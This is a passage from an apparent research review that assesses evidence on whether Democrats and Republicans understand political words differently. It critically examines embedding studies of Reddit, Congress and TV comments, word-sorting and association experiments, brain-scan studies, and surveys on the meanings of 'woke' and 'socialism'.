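Ding and colleagues also tested whether divergence on television forecast divergence among Twitter users who mentioned or replied to the two channels. It did for "racism" and "immigration", with a lag of two or three months. For "climate change", divergence on Twitter forecast divergence on television. For "police" and "health care", the keywords with the highest scores, neither forecast the other. These results don't establish that one caused the other, because a single event can change how people talk on television and then, a little later, on Twitter.

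Shortage of text is a bigger concern in the 2017 psychology study that *CommunityLM* cites for the claim that party predicts how people understand words. Before studying ordinary voters, the psychologists compared what candidates said in the Republican and Democratic primary debates between 1999 and 2016, excluding the 2004 and 2012 elections. They tagged 135 political terms by party and election, which gave six versions of each term, and described each version by its similarity to the other terms. Versions from opposite parties differed more than versions from the same party, and the gap between the parties widened over time.

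Each term's embedding had 4,000 numbers, but a term had to appear only five times to be included. The program used up to five words on either side of a term, so a term that appeared five times had at most 50 neighbouring words from which to set its 4,000 numbers. The psychologists reduced this problem by starting the non-political vocabulary from embeddings that other researchers had trained on 16 billion words. They also got the same results from a simpler model that required each term to appear at least ten times.

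Comparing each party with itself in other elections was a partial check on noise, since having little text would make those comparisons noisy too. But it did not control for subject matter, because the parties hold their primary debates separately and the candidates were answering different questions. With so few speakers, one candidate's habits can also affect the results a great deal. In Donald Trump's embeddings, "deal" and "business" were close to many other concepts, including "family" and "education". This may reflect how Trump talks more than what Republicans mean by "family".

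### Reddit and Congress

The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether the parties' usage is diverging. Yitzchak and colleagues divided their Reddit comments into 11 periods between 2008 and 2023 and measured the distance between the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of 850 political words in each period. For each word, they then tested whether later periods had larger distances than earlier ones more often than expected by chance. The distance rose for 119 words, fell for 5, and showed no significant trend for 566. The rest were too rare to test.

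Chance can't explain such a lopsided result, because at a 5% threshold about 35 of the 690 words tested would show a trend by luck, roughly half rising and half falling. But the words are not independent. All the words in a period come from the same comments and the same round of training, so a change in the comments could increase many distances together.

The comments did change between 2018 and 2020, as the total amount of text grew about fivefold and the ratio of right-leaning to left-leaning text rose from under 5 to 1 to 18 to 1. In total, the right-leaning forums supplied 78.5 million words and the left-leaning ones 7.6 million. It is unclear whether these changes would increase or decrease the distances. More text makes embeddings less noisy, which should bring the two versions of a word together. But training on very little text can leave all words bunched together, in which case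 more text would let them spread out. Yitzchak and colleagues say that their analyses are robust to the imbalance, but they report no noise floor. They could estimate one by randomly assigning comments to the two sides within each period, much as Gentzkow and colleagues did with speakers in Congress, and checking whether the distances still rise.

There is some evidence that the rise is more than an artefact. When Yitzchak and colleagues grouped the words by subject, the groups with significant rises included political ideologies, crime and policing, guns, and LGBTQ and gender issues. Government titles such as "senator" and general insults such as "idiot" showed no trend, though they would probably have risen too if the growing amount of text were the whole explanation. Some changes are small, however. The distance for "poverty" rose from 0.157 in 2008–2017 to 0.171 in 2018–2023.

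Robinette and colleagues built a noise floor into their study of congressional newsletters. For each election term in each year, they took the 100 words closest to it in frequency among those both parties used, computed the distance between the parties on each word, and reported the election term's percentile rank. The parties are further apart on a term at the 90th percentile than on 90% of comparably common words, while a term near the 50th percentile is typical.

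Most of the terms did not stand out. "Election" never rose above the 50th percentile. The clearest exception was "certification", which rose from an average of the 18th percentile in its first three years to the 72nd in its last three. The dispute over certifying the 2020 presidential result is an obvious possible cause, though the percentiles don't show what changed. "Illegal" rose by 44 points, but Republicans used it seven times as often as Democrats, and Robinette and colleagues consider the Democratic figures unstable. "Integrity" rose by 14 points and "fraud" by 7.

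These percentiles can miss a divergence that affects the whole vocabulary. The 100 comparison words come from the same partisan newsletters, so their distances include any real differences in how the parties use them. If the parties started using every word differently, every distance would grow, but the election terms could stay in the middle of the ranking. In the Reddit study, by contrast, a general increase in noise would look like a general divergence. Both results could be right, since usage may be drifting apart across the whole vocabulary, with election terms drifting no faster than the rest. To find out, researchers would have to apply random relabelling to both collections.

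Robinette and colleagues found much sharper differences when they looked at the words each party used most like a given term, called its nearest neighbours. In 2021, the nearest neighbours of "ballot" included "prepaid", "postage" and "postmarked" for Democrats, and "harvesting", "signature verification" and "identification" for Republicans. To compare two lists of ten neighbours, they divided the number of shared words by the total number of different words across the two lists. Lists that share two words contain 18 different words, so they score 2/18, or about 0.11. To estimate how much overlap to expect by chance, they split each party's newsletters into random halves and compared the halves' lists. They counted overlap between the parties as meaningfully low only when it fell below the overlap within either party.

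A word can be an ordinary distance apart in the two parties' texts and still have very different neighbours, because a modest shift in its position can replace most of a ten-word list. The random halves show how much a list would change by chance. They do not show whether the parties' lists for "ballot" differ more than their lists for other words of similar frequency, which is what the percentiles are meant to test. The neighbours are therefore good evidence that the parties write about ballots in different contexts, but poor evidence that "ballot" is an unusually divided word.

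Differences in grammar can also change a word's neighbours. In 2021, 64% of Republican uses of "integrity" were part of the phrase "election integrity", compared with 17% of Democratic uses. Democrats more often wrote "the integrity of our elections", which could mean the same thing and still give "integrity" different neighbours.

### Mirrored opinions

The most striking translations by KhudaBukhsh and colleagues pair a word with its near opposite. Translated from the language of CNN's commenters into that of Fox's, "socialism" became "capitalism", "solar" became "fossil", and "kkk" (the Ku Klux Klan) became "blm" (Black Lives Matter). These pairs don't necessarily show that the two audiences give the words different meanings.

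A simpler explanation is that the program matches "KKK" with "BLM" because the two names occur in the same kinds of sentences. Some people commenting on CNN's videos called the KKK a hate group and terrorists, and some people commenting on Fox's videos said the same of Black Lives Matter. But both groups know which organisation is which. If "KKK" meant for one audience what "BLM" means for the other, a CNN commenter who attacked the KKK would be attacking Black Lives Matter.

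The two sides can disagree in this way only because they share so much meaning. Each has to understand "hate group" and "terrorists" as serious accusations and know whom the other is accusing. If any expression here denotes different things to the two sides, it is more likely to be "hate group" than either name. Testing this would require fully described cases, as it did for Ann and Ben with "socialism".

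KhudaBukhsh and colleagues describe two ways in which different words can match, and neither involves one word with two meanings. The words may be two names for one thing, such as "Pelosi" and the insulting "Pelousy". Or they may name different things about which the two audiences say similar things. For example, CNN's Jake Tapper is matched with Fox's Sean Hannity because each has admirers who call him a great interviewer. Some mismatches do not reflect opinions at all. In a random sample of 100, 23 were near-synonyms, such as "allegations" and "accusations", and 3 were spelling mistakes.

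Enggaard and colleagues found the same mirroring on Reddit, where the r/Democrats embedding of "republican" lay closest to the r/Republican embedding of "democrat". They also developed a method for examining such differences, in which they subtract one forum's vector for a word from the other's and look at which words lie towards each end of the resulting direction. For "republican", the r/Republican end had words about candidates, such as "constructive" and "hopeful", and the r/Democrats end had "filth", "treasonous" and "brainwash". The difference is in how each forum feels about Republicans, and there is no sign that the forums disagree about who the Republicans are.

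### Subjects, audiences and senses

People also use a word differently when they have different things to talk about. In r/Democrats, "suppression" tended to appear with legislatures and gerrymandering, and in r/Republican with speech and censorship. Members of both forums could mean the same thing by the word but worry about different victims. The stated purpose of r/Democrats is to help get Democrats elected, while r/Republican is meant as a place to discuss issues. Enggaard and colleagues found a matching pattern across the whole vocabulary, with members of r/Democrats using words more in connection with elections and courts, and members of r/Republican more in connection with policy subjects such as immigration and spending.

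The same people can change how they use a word from one conversation to the next. An, Kwak and colleagues (2019), in *Political Discussions in Homogeneous and Cross-Cutting Communication Spaces*, identified 6,021 supporters of Hillary Clinton and 66,074 supporters of Donald Trump on Reddit in 2016. They sorted these users' comments by whom they were replying to, trained embeddings on each kind of conversation and aligned them. The baseline was how supporters used a word among themselves. For "women", the distances from that baseline were:

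| | Replying to people of unknown leaning | Replying to the other candidate's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Trump supporters | 0.16 | 0.59 |

When Trump supporters replied to Clinton supporters, "women" appeared near words such as "accusers" and "harassed". They were arguing about a different subject, and presumably still used the word to mean women. Part of the jump to 0.59 may also be noise. In r/politics, the largest forum open to both sides, Trump supporters left about 3.4 million comments, but only about 295,000 of these were replies to Clinton supporters, so the embeddings for those replies were trained on much less text. Still, if an audience can change one group's usage this much, comparing how Democrats and Republicans each talk among themselves may partly measure which subjects each group likes to discuss in private.

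Words with several senses cause a further problem. "Vet" can mean an animal doctor or a military veteran. Suppose the first sense has the vector (1, 0), the second has (0, 1), and a word's embedding is the average of its uses. If people on the left mean the animal doctor 80% of the time and people on the right 20% of the time, the two embeddings of "vet" are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.32/0.68, or 0.47, so the distance is 0.53. That is larger than the distance for "freedom", even though everyone knows both senses of "vet". In the Reddit forums, Enggaard and colleagues found a large distance for "settlement", which both sides used for inhabited places and for legal agreements.

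In *Evolving linguistic divergence on polarizing social media*, Karjus and Cuskley (2023) read tweets to check whether words with different embeddings on each side also differed in meaning. They collected about 1.5 million tweets from 2021 by 10,986 Americans, whom they sorted by whether they followed only left-leaning or only right-leaning news outlets. They trained and aligned embeddings for 3,582 words and emoji, then picked eight with large distances between the two sides, including "woke", "vet", "lit" and a crying face. They read 320 pairs of tweets and rated how similar the item's meaning was in each pair, from 1 for unrelated to 4 for identical. Half of the pairs had one tweet from each side. The rest had two tweets from the same side, which showed how much a word's meaning varied within each group.

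For these eight items, the ratings and the embeddings gave nearly opposite rankings, with a correlation of −0.9. Emoji caused most of the mismatch. For example, the embeddings put the two sides' versions of the crying face some distance apart, but the two readers judged that both sides usually meant much the same thing by it. Eight items from the divergent end of the list are too few to show that the embeddings of the other 3,574 are unreliable, and the readers were the researchers themselves. Still, the check tested meaning in context directly, which embedding distances do not.

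When Karjus and Cuskley read the tweets, they found that the meanings of "woke" and "vet" varied both between the sides and within each side. People on the left used "woke" both for waking up and for being alert to prejudice. People on the right were more likely to mean a veteran by "vet", but both senses of the word occurred on both sides. None of the eight items had split into one meaning for the left and another for the right.

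## Experiments on whether party predicts how people understand words

Comparing texts shows how people use a word, but to learn how they understand it, researchers have to present the word to them and observe their responses. The much-cited evidence that party predicts understanding comes from such an experiment, the last part of the 2017 psychology study by Ping Li and colleagues, which began with the primary debates.

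### Sorting fifty political nouns

The psychologists recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants rated how much they shared each party's values, and the psychologists assigned them to the party they rated higher. Dropping independents and people who leaned equally towards both parties left 160 Democrats and 164 Republicans.

Each participant sorted 50 political nouns into up to ten groups. They put words with more similar meanings closer together within each group, then placed similar groups next to each other. The psychologists laid the groups end to end to make one line of 50 words. They measured the distance between two words as the number of steps from one to the other, which ranged from 1 for neighbours to 49 for the words at the two ends.

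For each word, the psychologists then used a decision tree to guess every participant's party from that word's distances to the other 49. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions where each answer determines the next question. In their example, one question is whether "police" is less than 20 steps from "women", and a yes makes a guess of "Republican" more likely. To avoid testing a tree on the people it was built from, they built it from 323 participants, used it to guess the party of the one left out, and repeated this until everyone had been left out once.

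Blind guessing would get about 162 of the 324 right. The psychologists counted a word as predictive if its tree guessed at least 177 correctly, and 43 of the 50 words met that threshold. The most predictive word was "police", with 269 correct guesses, or 83%.

### How much does the 83% tell us?

Luck can't plausibly explain the 269 correct guesses for "police". On average, 162 of 324 blind guesses would be correct, with a standard deviation of √(324 × ½ × ½) = 9, so 269 is almost twelve standard deviations above that average.

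The weaker results are less certain because each word had ten chances to pass. For each word, the psychologists built ten trees, with maximum depths from one to ten questions, and reported the most accurate. If sorting had nothing to do with party and the trees' scores were independent, each tree would have about a 5% chance of passing, and at least one would pass about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The real trees share many of their questions, so the true figure is lower, but a few of the 43 words may have passed by chance. Choosing the best of ten trees, or the best of 50 words, could not raise the number of correct guesses from 162 to 269.

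It is harder to say what the tree for "police" picked up. Imagine two people who sort seven words into the same three groups but put the groups in a different order:

- police, military, security / women, family / economy, business
- police, military, security / economy, business / women, family

"Police" is three steps from "women" in the first line and five in the second, although both people put the words in the same groups. With 50 words, a swap like this could move "women" by dozens of steps. If Democrats and Republicans tended to order the groups differently, "police" would predict party, but so would many other words, and the cause might be how people think about women or the economy rather than about police. For the same reason, the 43 predictive words are not independent findings.

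Sorting words is also different from defining them. The instructions asked about similarity of meaning, but "police" and "women" are not near-synonyms, so a participant who has to place them will probably go by which subjects seem to belong together. The Psychonomic Society's *Two languages and two worlds in America* explains the method with an imaginary rule in which Democrats put "police" closer to "women", the opposite of the psychologists' example. The two rules could be equally accurate, but neither would show whom a Democrat or a Republican counts as police.

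The psychologists conclude that how people understand words predicts their politics, and that their politics predicts how they understand words. The experiment tested only the first prediction. The second can be much weaker, because many clues together can identify a person's party even if party has only a modest influence on each one. Suppose that nine of the distances are each short for 65% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats, and are otherwise unrelated. If we guess "Republican" whenever most of the nine are short, we will be right 83% of the time. But if we know only that someone is a Republican and have to guess whether one particular distance is short, we will be right just 65% of the time.

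The claim that *CommunityLM* repeats is about the weaker direction, using people's party to predict how they understand a word. This is the direction that matters for a community language model, which has to produce a given party's understanding of a word.

Party may also be a proxy for race. In *Informational ecosystems partially explain differences in socioenvironmental conceptual associations* (2025), participants rated all 120 pairs of 16 concepts, including "police", "voting" and "fear", on a scale from −7 for opposites to 7 for extremely related. Ratings differed between American racial groups, and participants' information sources explained part of the difference. Since race and party are correlated in the United States, a tree that predicts party from "police" could be relying partly on differences between racial groups. This possibility weakens the inference that partisanship itself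 changed how people understand the word, though it doesn't make the predictions less accurate.

No other team seems to have published a repeat of the sorting task with new participants. We also don't know whether the voters arranged the words as their party's candidates did, because, according to the Psychonomic Society, the task produced too little data to compare the two directly. Li answered that, judging by earlier research, voters probably form associations through the same basic mechanisms that the computer models capture. This is plausible but still an assumption, and anyone who trains a model on politicians' speeches to learn how voters understand words relies on it.

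### Saying what comes to mind

The same 324 people also did a free-association task, which gets much less attention. They saw 53 words, including the 50 they had just sorted, and wrote the first three words each brought to mind.

Most of the common answers were not political. People responded to "family" with "love" and "home", and to "education" with "school" and "teacher". The answers closely resembled norms from 1998, which were based on more than 6,000 people's responses to about 5,000 words. They were much less like the candidates' speeches, where the words closest to "education" were "women" and "family" for Hillary Clinton and "money" and "Democrat" for Donald Trump.

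The comparison with the norms treats the participants as one group, so it could hide differences between Democrats and Republicans. But the participants had just sorted political nouns, which should have made them think of politics, and their most common associations were still ordinary ones. Party may affect how people arrange "family" among 49 political words without much changing what the word usually means to them.

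Halpern and Rodríguez (2018), in *Partisan Representations*, compared the associations of Democrats and Republicans. They asked 1,056 people on Mechanical Turk to list words they associated with "welfare", "government", "American values", "Republican" and "Democrat". A typical list had about 14 words. They call what they measured a "semantic representation", but define this as whatever makes some ideas more likely than others to come to mind, which is mostly connotation in this report's terms.

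They modelled the listing of words as a random walk. Each party has a network of words for each cue. The walk starts at one word with some probability, moves to another with some probability, and adds a word to the list the first time it gets there. If it returns to a word already on the list, it adds nothing and moves on. Here is an invented example for someone who responds to "welfare" with "poor" and then "taxes":

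| | Probability of starting at "poor" | Probability of moving from "poor" to "taxes" | Probability of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic network | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Republican network | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

The list is more than twice as probable on the Republican network, so the model classifies the person who wrote it as a Republican. Halpern and Rodríguez estimated the networks from nine tenths of the participants, predicted the party of the remaining tenth, and repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had tested everyone.

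The guesses were more accurate than chance for all five cues, but never much above 70%. "Democrat" and "Republican" showed the largest differences. When Halpern and Rodríguez built networks for men and women instead, they found a significant difference only for "Republican". So the method does not find a large difference between every pair of groups, and party divides people's associations with these words more than gender does.

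The lower accuracy does not contradict the 2017 result, since the tasks were different and 83% was the best score among 50 words. Halpern and Rodríguez also had to discard a lot of information. Democrats gave 1,291 different words in response to "welfare" and Republicans gave 912, but the networks for each cue included only the 30 most common. Both studies detected party differences in how people connect political words.

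Halpern and Rodríguez also tested whether these associations were related to people's political views. They scored each list as the logarithm of its probability on the Republican network minus the logarithm of its probability on the Democratic one. The list in the example scores ln(0.12/0.05), or about 0.88. They then compared the scores with participants' answers to a question about whether the government should guarantee a minimum standard of living, on a scale from −3 (most liberal) to 3 (most conservative). Each additional point on the "welfare" score went with an answer 0.34 points more conservative. Among people with the same party and ideology, the figure fell to 0.10, which was still statistically significant.

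So knowing which words "welfare" brings to mind helps a little in predicting people's views of welfare, even when their party and ideology are already known. The direction of influence is unclear. Halpern and Rodríguez favour a theory in which people answer a survey question by sampling ideas from memory and averaging how good or bad they seem, which would mean that the associations produce the attitude. But someone who already dislikes welfare programmes would also be likely to think of unpleasant words.

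Halpern and Rodríguez also measured how pleasant the words in each list were by averaging existing ratings, which cover 13,915 words and run from 1 (makes people feel unhappy) to 9 (makes people feel happy). A one-point higher average was associated with an answer 0.66 points more liberal, or 0.31 points after controlling for party and ideology.

For the cue "Republican", the Democratic network contained a tight cluster of "corrupt", "greedy", "ignorant", "liar", "racist", "selfish" and "uncaring". The cluster's average pleasantness was 2.7, compared with 5.6 and 5.8 for the network's other two clusters. As on Reddit, the words express a low opinion of Republicans. The parties' associations differed most for their own names, even though what those names refer to is less in doubt than for any other cue.

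### How much do people vary within a party?

A difference between the average Democrat and the average Republican may be small compared with the differences among Democrats. For *Imagined otherness fuels blatant dehumanization of outgroups* (2024), researchers asked 200 people to each list 15 words they associated with America. The answers contained 955 different words, of which 582 appeared only once and only "freedom" appeared more than a hundred times.

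Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a concept exist in the population. They recruited 1,799 people and gave each one an animal or an American politician as a target. Someone whose target was "finch" would see two other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and choose the one more similar to a finch. The nine other animals made 36 pairs, and everyone saw each pair twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not choosing at random, but two different people were as likely to disagree as to agree.

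To decide which differences were large enough to count as different concepts, Marti and colleagues used a statistical model that clusters people with similar answers. The model is initially weighted towards few clusters. For three people, the starting probabilities are 1/3 that all three share a concept, 1/2 that two share one and the third has another, and 1/6 that all three have different ones. The answers then shift these probabilities. The model also allows for people sometimes contradicting themselves, so a few stray answers are not enough to create a new cluster.

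With up to about 100 people per target, the model found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept and between 9 and 19 of each politician. Marti and colleagues also estimated how often two people chosen at random would share a version:

| | Versions found in the sample | Chance that two people share one |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 5 to 13 | 14% to 70% |
| Politicians | 9 to 19 | 13% to 33% |

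A second experiment reached similar numbers by asking another 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart.

Marti and colleagues do not report how many of these differences follow party lines, but their results indicate that party does not explain all of them. If half the population were Democrats, half were Republicans, and only party mattered, there would be two versions of "Trump", and two people chosen at random would share one half the time. The highest rate of sharing for any politician was 33%.

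In an evenly split population, about half of all pairs of people belong to the same party. Even if no Democrat shared a version with a Republican, an overall figure of 33% would mean that two members of the same party shared one only 66% of the time. For the politician at 13%, that would fall to 26%. Some people surely do share a version across party lines, so the real figures must be lower. Party can therefore explain only part of the variation, even for politicians, and presumably has very little to do with how people think about finches.

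These versions have the same denotation, however, because everyone in the study who thought about Trump was thinking about the same man. Nearly everyone also agreed that he was rich and not humble, but they disagreed about whether he was interesting. Similarity judgements also depend on which features people compare. A penguin is like a chicken because both are birds, and like a whale because both swim, and two people who choose differently could still point to exactly the same penguins at a zoo. Marti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but reply that a stable difference in people's answers still indicates some underlying difference. That is true, but the underlying difference need not cause a misunderstanding.

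An earlier experiment by the same group came closer to testing denotation. In *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) asked 104 people to classify borderline cases, such as whether it is justice or injustice when "a murderer is killed", or whether making murder illegal is freedom or prohibition. Half of the participants judged cases for ten political words, including "freedom", "equality" and "healthcare". The other half did so for ten very common words, such as "adult", "day" and "friend". A 17-year-old, for example, could be an adult or a child.

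The median estimate was about five versions per word, and it was no higher for the political words than for the common ones. If political conflict had led people to use political words in different senses, we would expect "justice" to have more versions than "day", or at least more clearly divided ones. But the sample was small, and the researchers deliberately chose cases that people would disagree about, which makes any word's meaning look more divided than it is in everyday use. Some cases also invite an opinion. A person who says that taking wealth from the rich and giving it to the poor is "inequality" may be objecting to the policy rather than applying a different concept of equality. The result would be more informative if the cases were described as fully as the ones proposed for Ann and Ben, and if we knew each participant's party.

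Both experiments also asked people to guess how many others would agree with them. In the 2023 experiment, participants usually guessed about two thirds, almost regardless of how many really did, though guesses rose somewhat when agreement was very high. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared tended to think they were in the majority. Martí and colleagues had found the same overconfidence in 2019 for both political and everyday words.

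This partly supports Li's worry that people fail to notice when they understand a word differently. But people also overestimated agreement about animals, so the failure is not unique to partisans. Two Democrats discussing justice can also misunderstand each other, and they may be less likely to suspect it than a Democrat and a Republican.

### Do partisans' brains respond differently to the same word?

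People can misreport their associations or give the answers they think a good Democrat or Republican should give. Brain scans avoid this problem because people can't easily produce a partisan pattern of blood flow on purpose. In 2023, a team led by Daantje de Bruin and Oriel FeldmanHall scanned 44 people, half liberal and half conservative, while they read political words and watched political videos. The main findings appear in Brown University's *Study offers neurological explanation for how brains bias partisans against new information*.

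In the first task, participants saw single words such as "abortion", "immigration", "gangs" and "freedom", and pressed a button to indicate whether each was political. The scanner recorded changes in blood flow, a rough measure of which parts of the brain are active. The team compared the patterns of activity that each word produced in different people, and found them more similar between people who shared an ideology than between people who did not.

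The participants then watched a neutrally worded news clip about abortion and a heated exchange about police brutality and immigration from the 2016 vice-presidential debate. Activity rose and fell together more closely in people of the same ideology, who also tended to divide the videos into segments at the same points. FeldmanHall attributes part of the synchrony during the videos to similarities in how people on the same side represent political words.

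Brown University's announcement gives the direction of these differences but no effect sizes, so readers cannot tell how much of the variation between people ideology accounts for. The number of comparisons can also make the sample look larger than it is. Twenty-two liberals and 22 conservatives form 462 pairs on the same side and 484 on opposite sides, but each person belongs to 43 of these pairs, so one unusual participant can affect many comparisons.

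The task was to decide whether each word was political, so the university goes a little too far in emphasising that the words produced partisan patterns even without any political context. Someone deciding whether "freedom" is political will naturally think about politics. If liberals and conservatives tend to decide differently, or find the decision easier for different words, this could contribute to the difference in brain activity.

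Even a large and reliable difference may not be a difference in what the words mean. In a summary on the University of Geneva's website, de Bruin reports that the effects appeared in brain regions often linked to emotional processing and to taking other people's perspectives. Two people who agree on which procedures count as abortion can still feel differently when they read the word. We would expect effects in regions linked to emotion in that case, so the finding fits a difference in connotation at least as well as a difference in denotation.

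Politics can also be related to how quickly people recognise a word, even when everybody knows what it means. In *COVIDisgust* (2022), more liberal participants recognised highly disgusting words faster than less disgusting ones, while more conservative participants showed the opposite pattern. People have to know a word to recognise it, and the result is not evidence that liberals and conservatives define the disgusting words differently.

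Similar brain responses also do not show that people share a meaning. Brown University's *Despite vast ideological differences, political extremists exhibit similar brain processing* (2025) describes another experiment by de Bruin and FeldmanHall with 44 participants, half from the left and half from the right. People with more extreme views showed heightened brain activity in response to politically charged material, and the activity was similar at both extremes. The far left and the far right probably share a strong emotional reaction rather than an interpretation of politics.

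Brain responses also differ between people on the same side of an issue. Zebarjadi, Kluge and colleagues (2025), in *Polarized neural responses to political narratives are sensitive to small variations*, scanned 40 people while they listened to stories about immigration in Finland. Responses diverged even between people who strongly supported immigration and people who supported it slightly less. A small difference in attitude is a simpler explanation for this than a difference in what the two groups mean by "immigration". A larger difference in attitude could explain much of what de Bruin's team found between liberals and conservatives.

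Brain scans would be better evidence about meaning if researchers also asked each participant which cases a word covers and how they feel about the word. They could then test whether patterns of brain activity are more similar between people who classify the cases alike but feel differently, or between people who feel alike but classify the cases differently.

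## Surveys of definitions and studies of how people interpret political speech

Researchers can ask people directly in a survey which cases a word covers and how they feel about it. Few surveys include both questions about the same word, and a single answer can easily mix the word's meaning with the person's feelings about it.

### What counts as "woke"?

In a March 2023 poll by the research company Ipsos, 78% of Democrats said that "woke" means being informed about, educated on and aware of social justice. Among Republicans, 56% said it means being overly politically correct and policing other people's words. VanDreew, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *What's woke?*, cite these figures when suggesting that the parties may understand the word differently. But "overly" expresses disapproval, so a Democrat and a Republican could both be thinking of the same colleague, who brings up racism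 at work and corrects people's language, and choose different definitions because only one of them likes what the colleague does.

VanDreew and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between randomly combined sets of features, to learn what people associate with the word "woke" without asking whether they approve. In November 2023, they showed 1,126 Americans five pairs of lists each and asked which list in each pair was more woke by their own understanding of the word. Every list had twelve entries, including a political party, a race, a gender, a company or product, a politician, a profession and a policy. One list might contain Democrats, Asians, Walmart, plumbers and book bans, and the other Republicans, Hispanics, Barbie, lawyers and universal health care. Because each entry appears in many random combinations, the share of its lists that people choose measures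 its influence, and a share of 50% means that the entry makes no difference.

Among all participants, entries with shares above 50% included Democrats, transgender people, Black Americans, the civil rights movement, Nancy Pelosi and being pro-choice. Entries with shares below 50% included Republicans, Donald Trump, the Ku Klux Klan, straight people and book bans. Neither Joe Biden nor Ron DeSantis, who was running for president on his opposition to wokeness, made a detectable difference.

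VanDreew and colleagues conclude that Democrats and Republicans broadly agree about what is woke, since the parties differed significantly on only 11 of the 100 entries. But we can't count all of the other 89 as agreement, because many entries appeared too rarely for the experiment to detect a moderate difference. If 450 of the participants belonged to each party, each party's members would judge 4,500 lists, and any one of the 19 companies and products would appear in about 237 of them. With so few lists, the parties' shares would have to differ by about nine percentage points for the difference to be significant.

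The correlation between the two parties' shares was only 0.31, which also looks more like modest than broad agreement. Here noise has the opposite effect, lowering the correlation even if the parties agree completely. Comparing random halves of one party would help measure this noise, as it does with embeddings. If two halves of the Democrats also correlated at only about 0.3, there would be little sign of a partisan difference.

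Republicans and Democrats seemed to rely on different cues. Two of the researchers labelled each entry as associated with the Democratic or the Republican Party, and as progressive or conservative on race and on gender. Republicans were more likely to call a list woke the more its entries leaned Democratic, while the race and gender labels had no clear effect on their choices. Democrats' choices followed the race and gender labels rather than the partisan balance. They mostly avoided lists with conservative entries, rather than picking lists with progressive ones. For example, Democrats treated the Ku Klux Klan as clearly opposed to wokeness, but its presence on a list had no detectable effect on Republicans' choices.

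The paper's introduction lists Black Lives Matter, along with Planned Parenthood and being pro-choice, among the things that both parties consider woke, but its results section reports that only Democrats clearly considered Black Lives Matter woke.

If Republicans apply "woke" to whatever belongs to the Democratic Party and Democrats apply it to progressive views on race and gender, the word has a different denotation for each party. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured what people associate with wokeness. Barbie was the only product that affected participants' choices, but someone who connects Barbie with wokeness might not think a doll can be woke. Participants also had to choose a list even when both seemed equally woke, as VanDreew and colleagues acknowledge.

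### How "woke" became an insult

The history of "woke" helps explain why two definitions are in circulation. In *The politics of language*, Bleich, AlZubaidy and colleagues (2025) tracked the word through mainstream news, Twitter and Google searches from 2010 to 2022. Black Americans first used it to encourage one another to stay aware of social and racial injustice. The political right then turned it into a word for what it saw as the left's hypersensitivity and oppressive tendencies. Bleich and colleagues call this politicized pejoration, in which political actors strategically make an existing word negative to undermine their opponents.

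Newspapers helped spread the negative use of "woke". *Politically Correct and Woke*, an earlier analysis by Bleich, covers 15,206 articles from four national newspapers that mentioned political correctness or wokeness between 1981 and 2020. The newspapers first wrote about wokeness in 2015, and as the word became common, its use was mostly pejorative. Many readers outside activist circles may therefore have first met it as an insult. Some of the criticism came from the left. The columnist Lindy West wrote in 2017 that even many progressives found it "obnoxious" to be woke.

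The denotation of "woke" may have changed along with its connotation, if the word now covers only people who are self-righteous about injustice, or anyone who votes for Democrats. Researchers could test this by asking members of both parties whether "woke" describes a man who reads a great deal about racial injustice, gives money to civil rights groups and never comments on how anyone else talks. He fits the definition most Democrats chose in the Ipsos poll but not the one most Republicans chose. Neither the poll nor the conjoint experiment included such a case.

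### Which countries are socialist?

Ozer, Sullivan and Van (2021), in *Viewed from Different Engels?*, surveyed 800 Americans in the summer of 2019 and asked which countries came to mind when they thought about socialist countries. They counted how many answers named American adversaries (Russia, China, Venezuela, Cuba and North Korea) and how many named friendly social democracies (Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands). They also measured how much more each person liked socialism than capitalism, on a scale from −6 to 6.

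People who disliked socialism tended to think of its most notorious examples. The model predicted that someone who rated socialism most negatively would name 1.33 more adversaries and about 0.3 fewer friendly countries than someone who rated it most positively. After accounting for how much people liked socialism, Ozer and colleagues found no detectable effect of party. The parties' examples probably still differ on average, because Republicans tend to like socialism less. In a second sample, the correlation between party and liking socialism was a moderate −0.5.

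Participants also rated six countries from −1 (very socialist) to 1 (very capitalist). The average rating for Russia, Venezuela and North Korea rose from −0.71 among people with the most negative view of socialism to 0.16, slightly on the capitalist side, among those with the most positive view. The pattern was reversed but very weak for Sweden, Norway and Denmark. Party, ideology and attitude toward socialism together accounted for about 24% of the variation in ratings of the first three countries, but less than 1% for the Nordic countries.

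People apply "socialist" to different countries, but this may be because they hold different beliefs about those countries, such as who owns the factories in Russia. Many participants seemed to know little about the subject, and the most common number of countries named from each of the two lists was zero. Ozer and colleagues think that people's feelings about socialism determine which examples they accept. The examples people know could also shape their feelings, since someone who grew up hearing about Sweden has more reason to like socialism than someone who grew up hearing about the Soviet Union.

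Despite strong feelings about the word, Ozer and colleagues found that linking policies to socialism had no large effect on average support for them. They asked the same 800 people about Social Security, welfare and free college, telling some that these policies are popular in many socialist countries and others that they are popular in many capitalist countries. On a seven-point scale, average support was 0.03 points lower with the socialist label, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way. People who disliked socialism did not react more negatively to the label than others did.

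In a second experiment, 530 people read an invented news article that criticised the 2020 Covid-19 stimulus bill and blamed its shortcomings on either socialism or capitalism. The two versions were otherwise the same. The statistical model gave these probabilities that a reader would call the article a fair portrayal of the system it blamed:

| Reader's view | Article blames socialism | Article blames capitalism |
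|---|---|---|
| Most favourable to socialism | 18% | 82% |
| Least favourable to socialism | 50% | 33% |

The label again had little effect on support, but this was a weak test. Ozer and colleagues measured support for the bill by asking whether people approved of the US government's response to the coronavirus and were satisfied with it. In 2020, many people would have based their answers on their views of President Trump rather than the bill. The first experiment is better evidence, although it attached the label to countries where the policies are popular rather than to the policies themselves. The label might have more effect when a candidate applies it to an unfamiliar plan.

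### Words that people like

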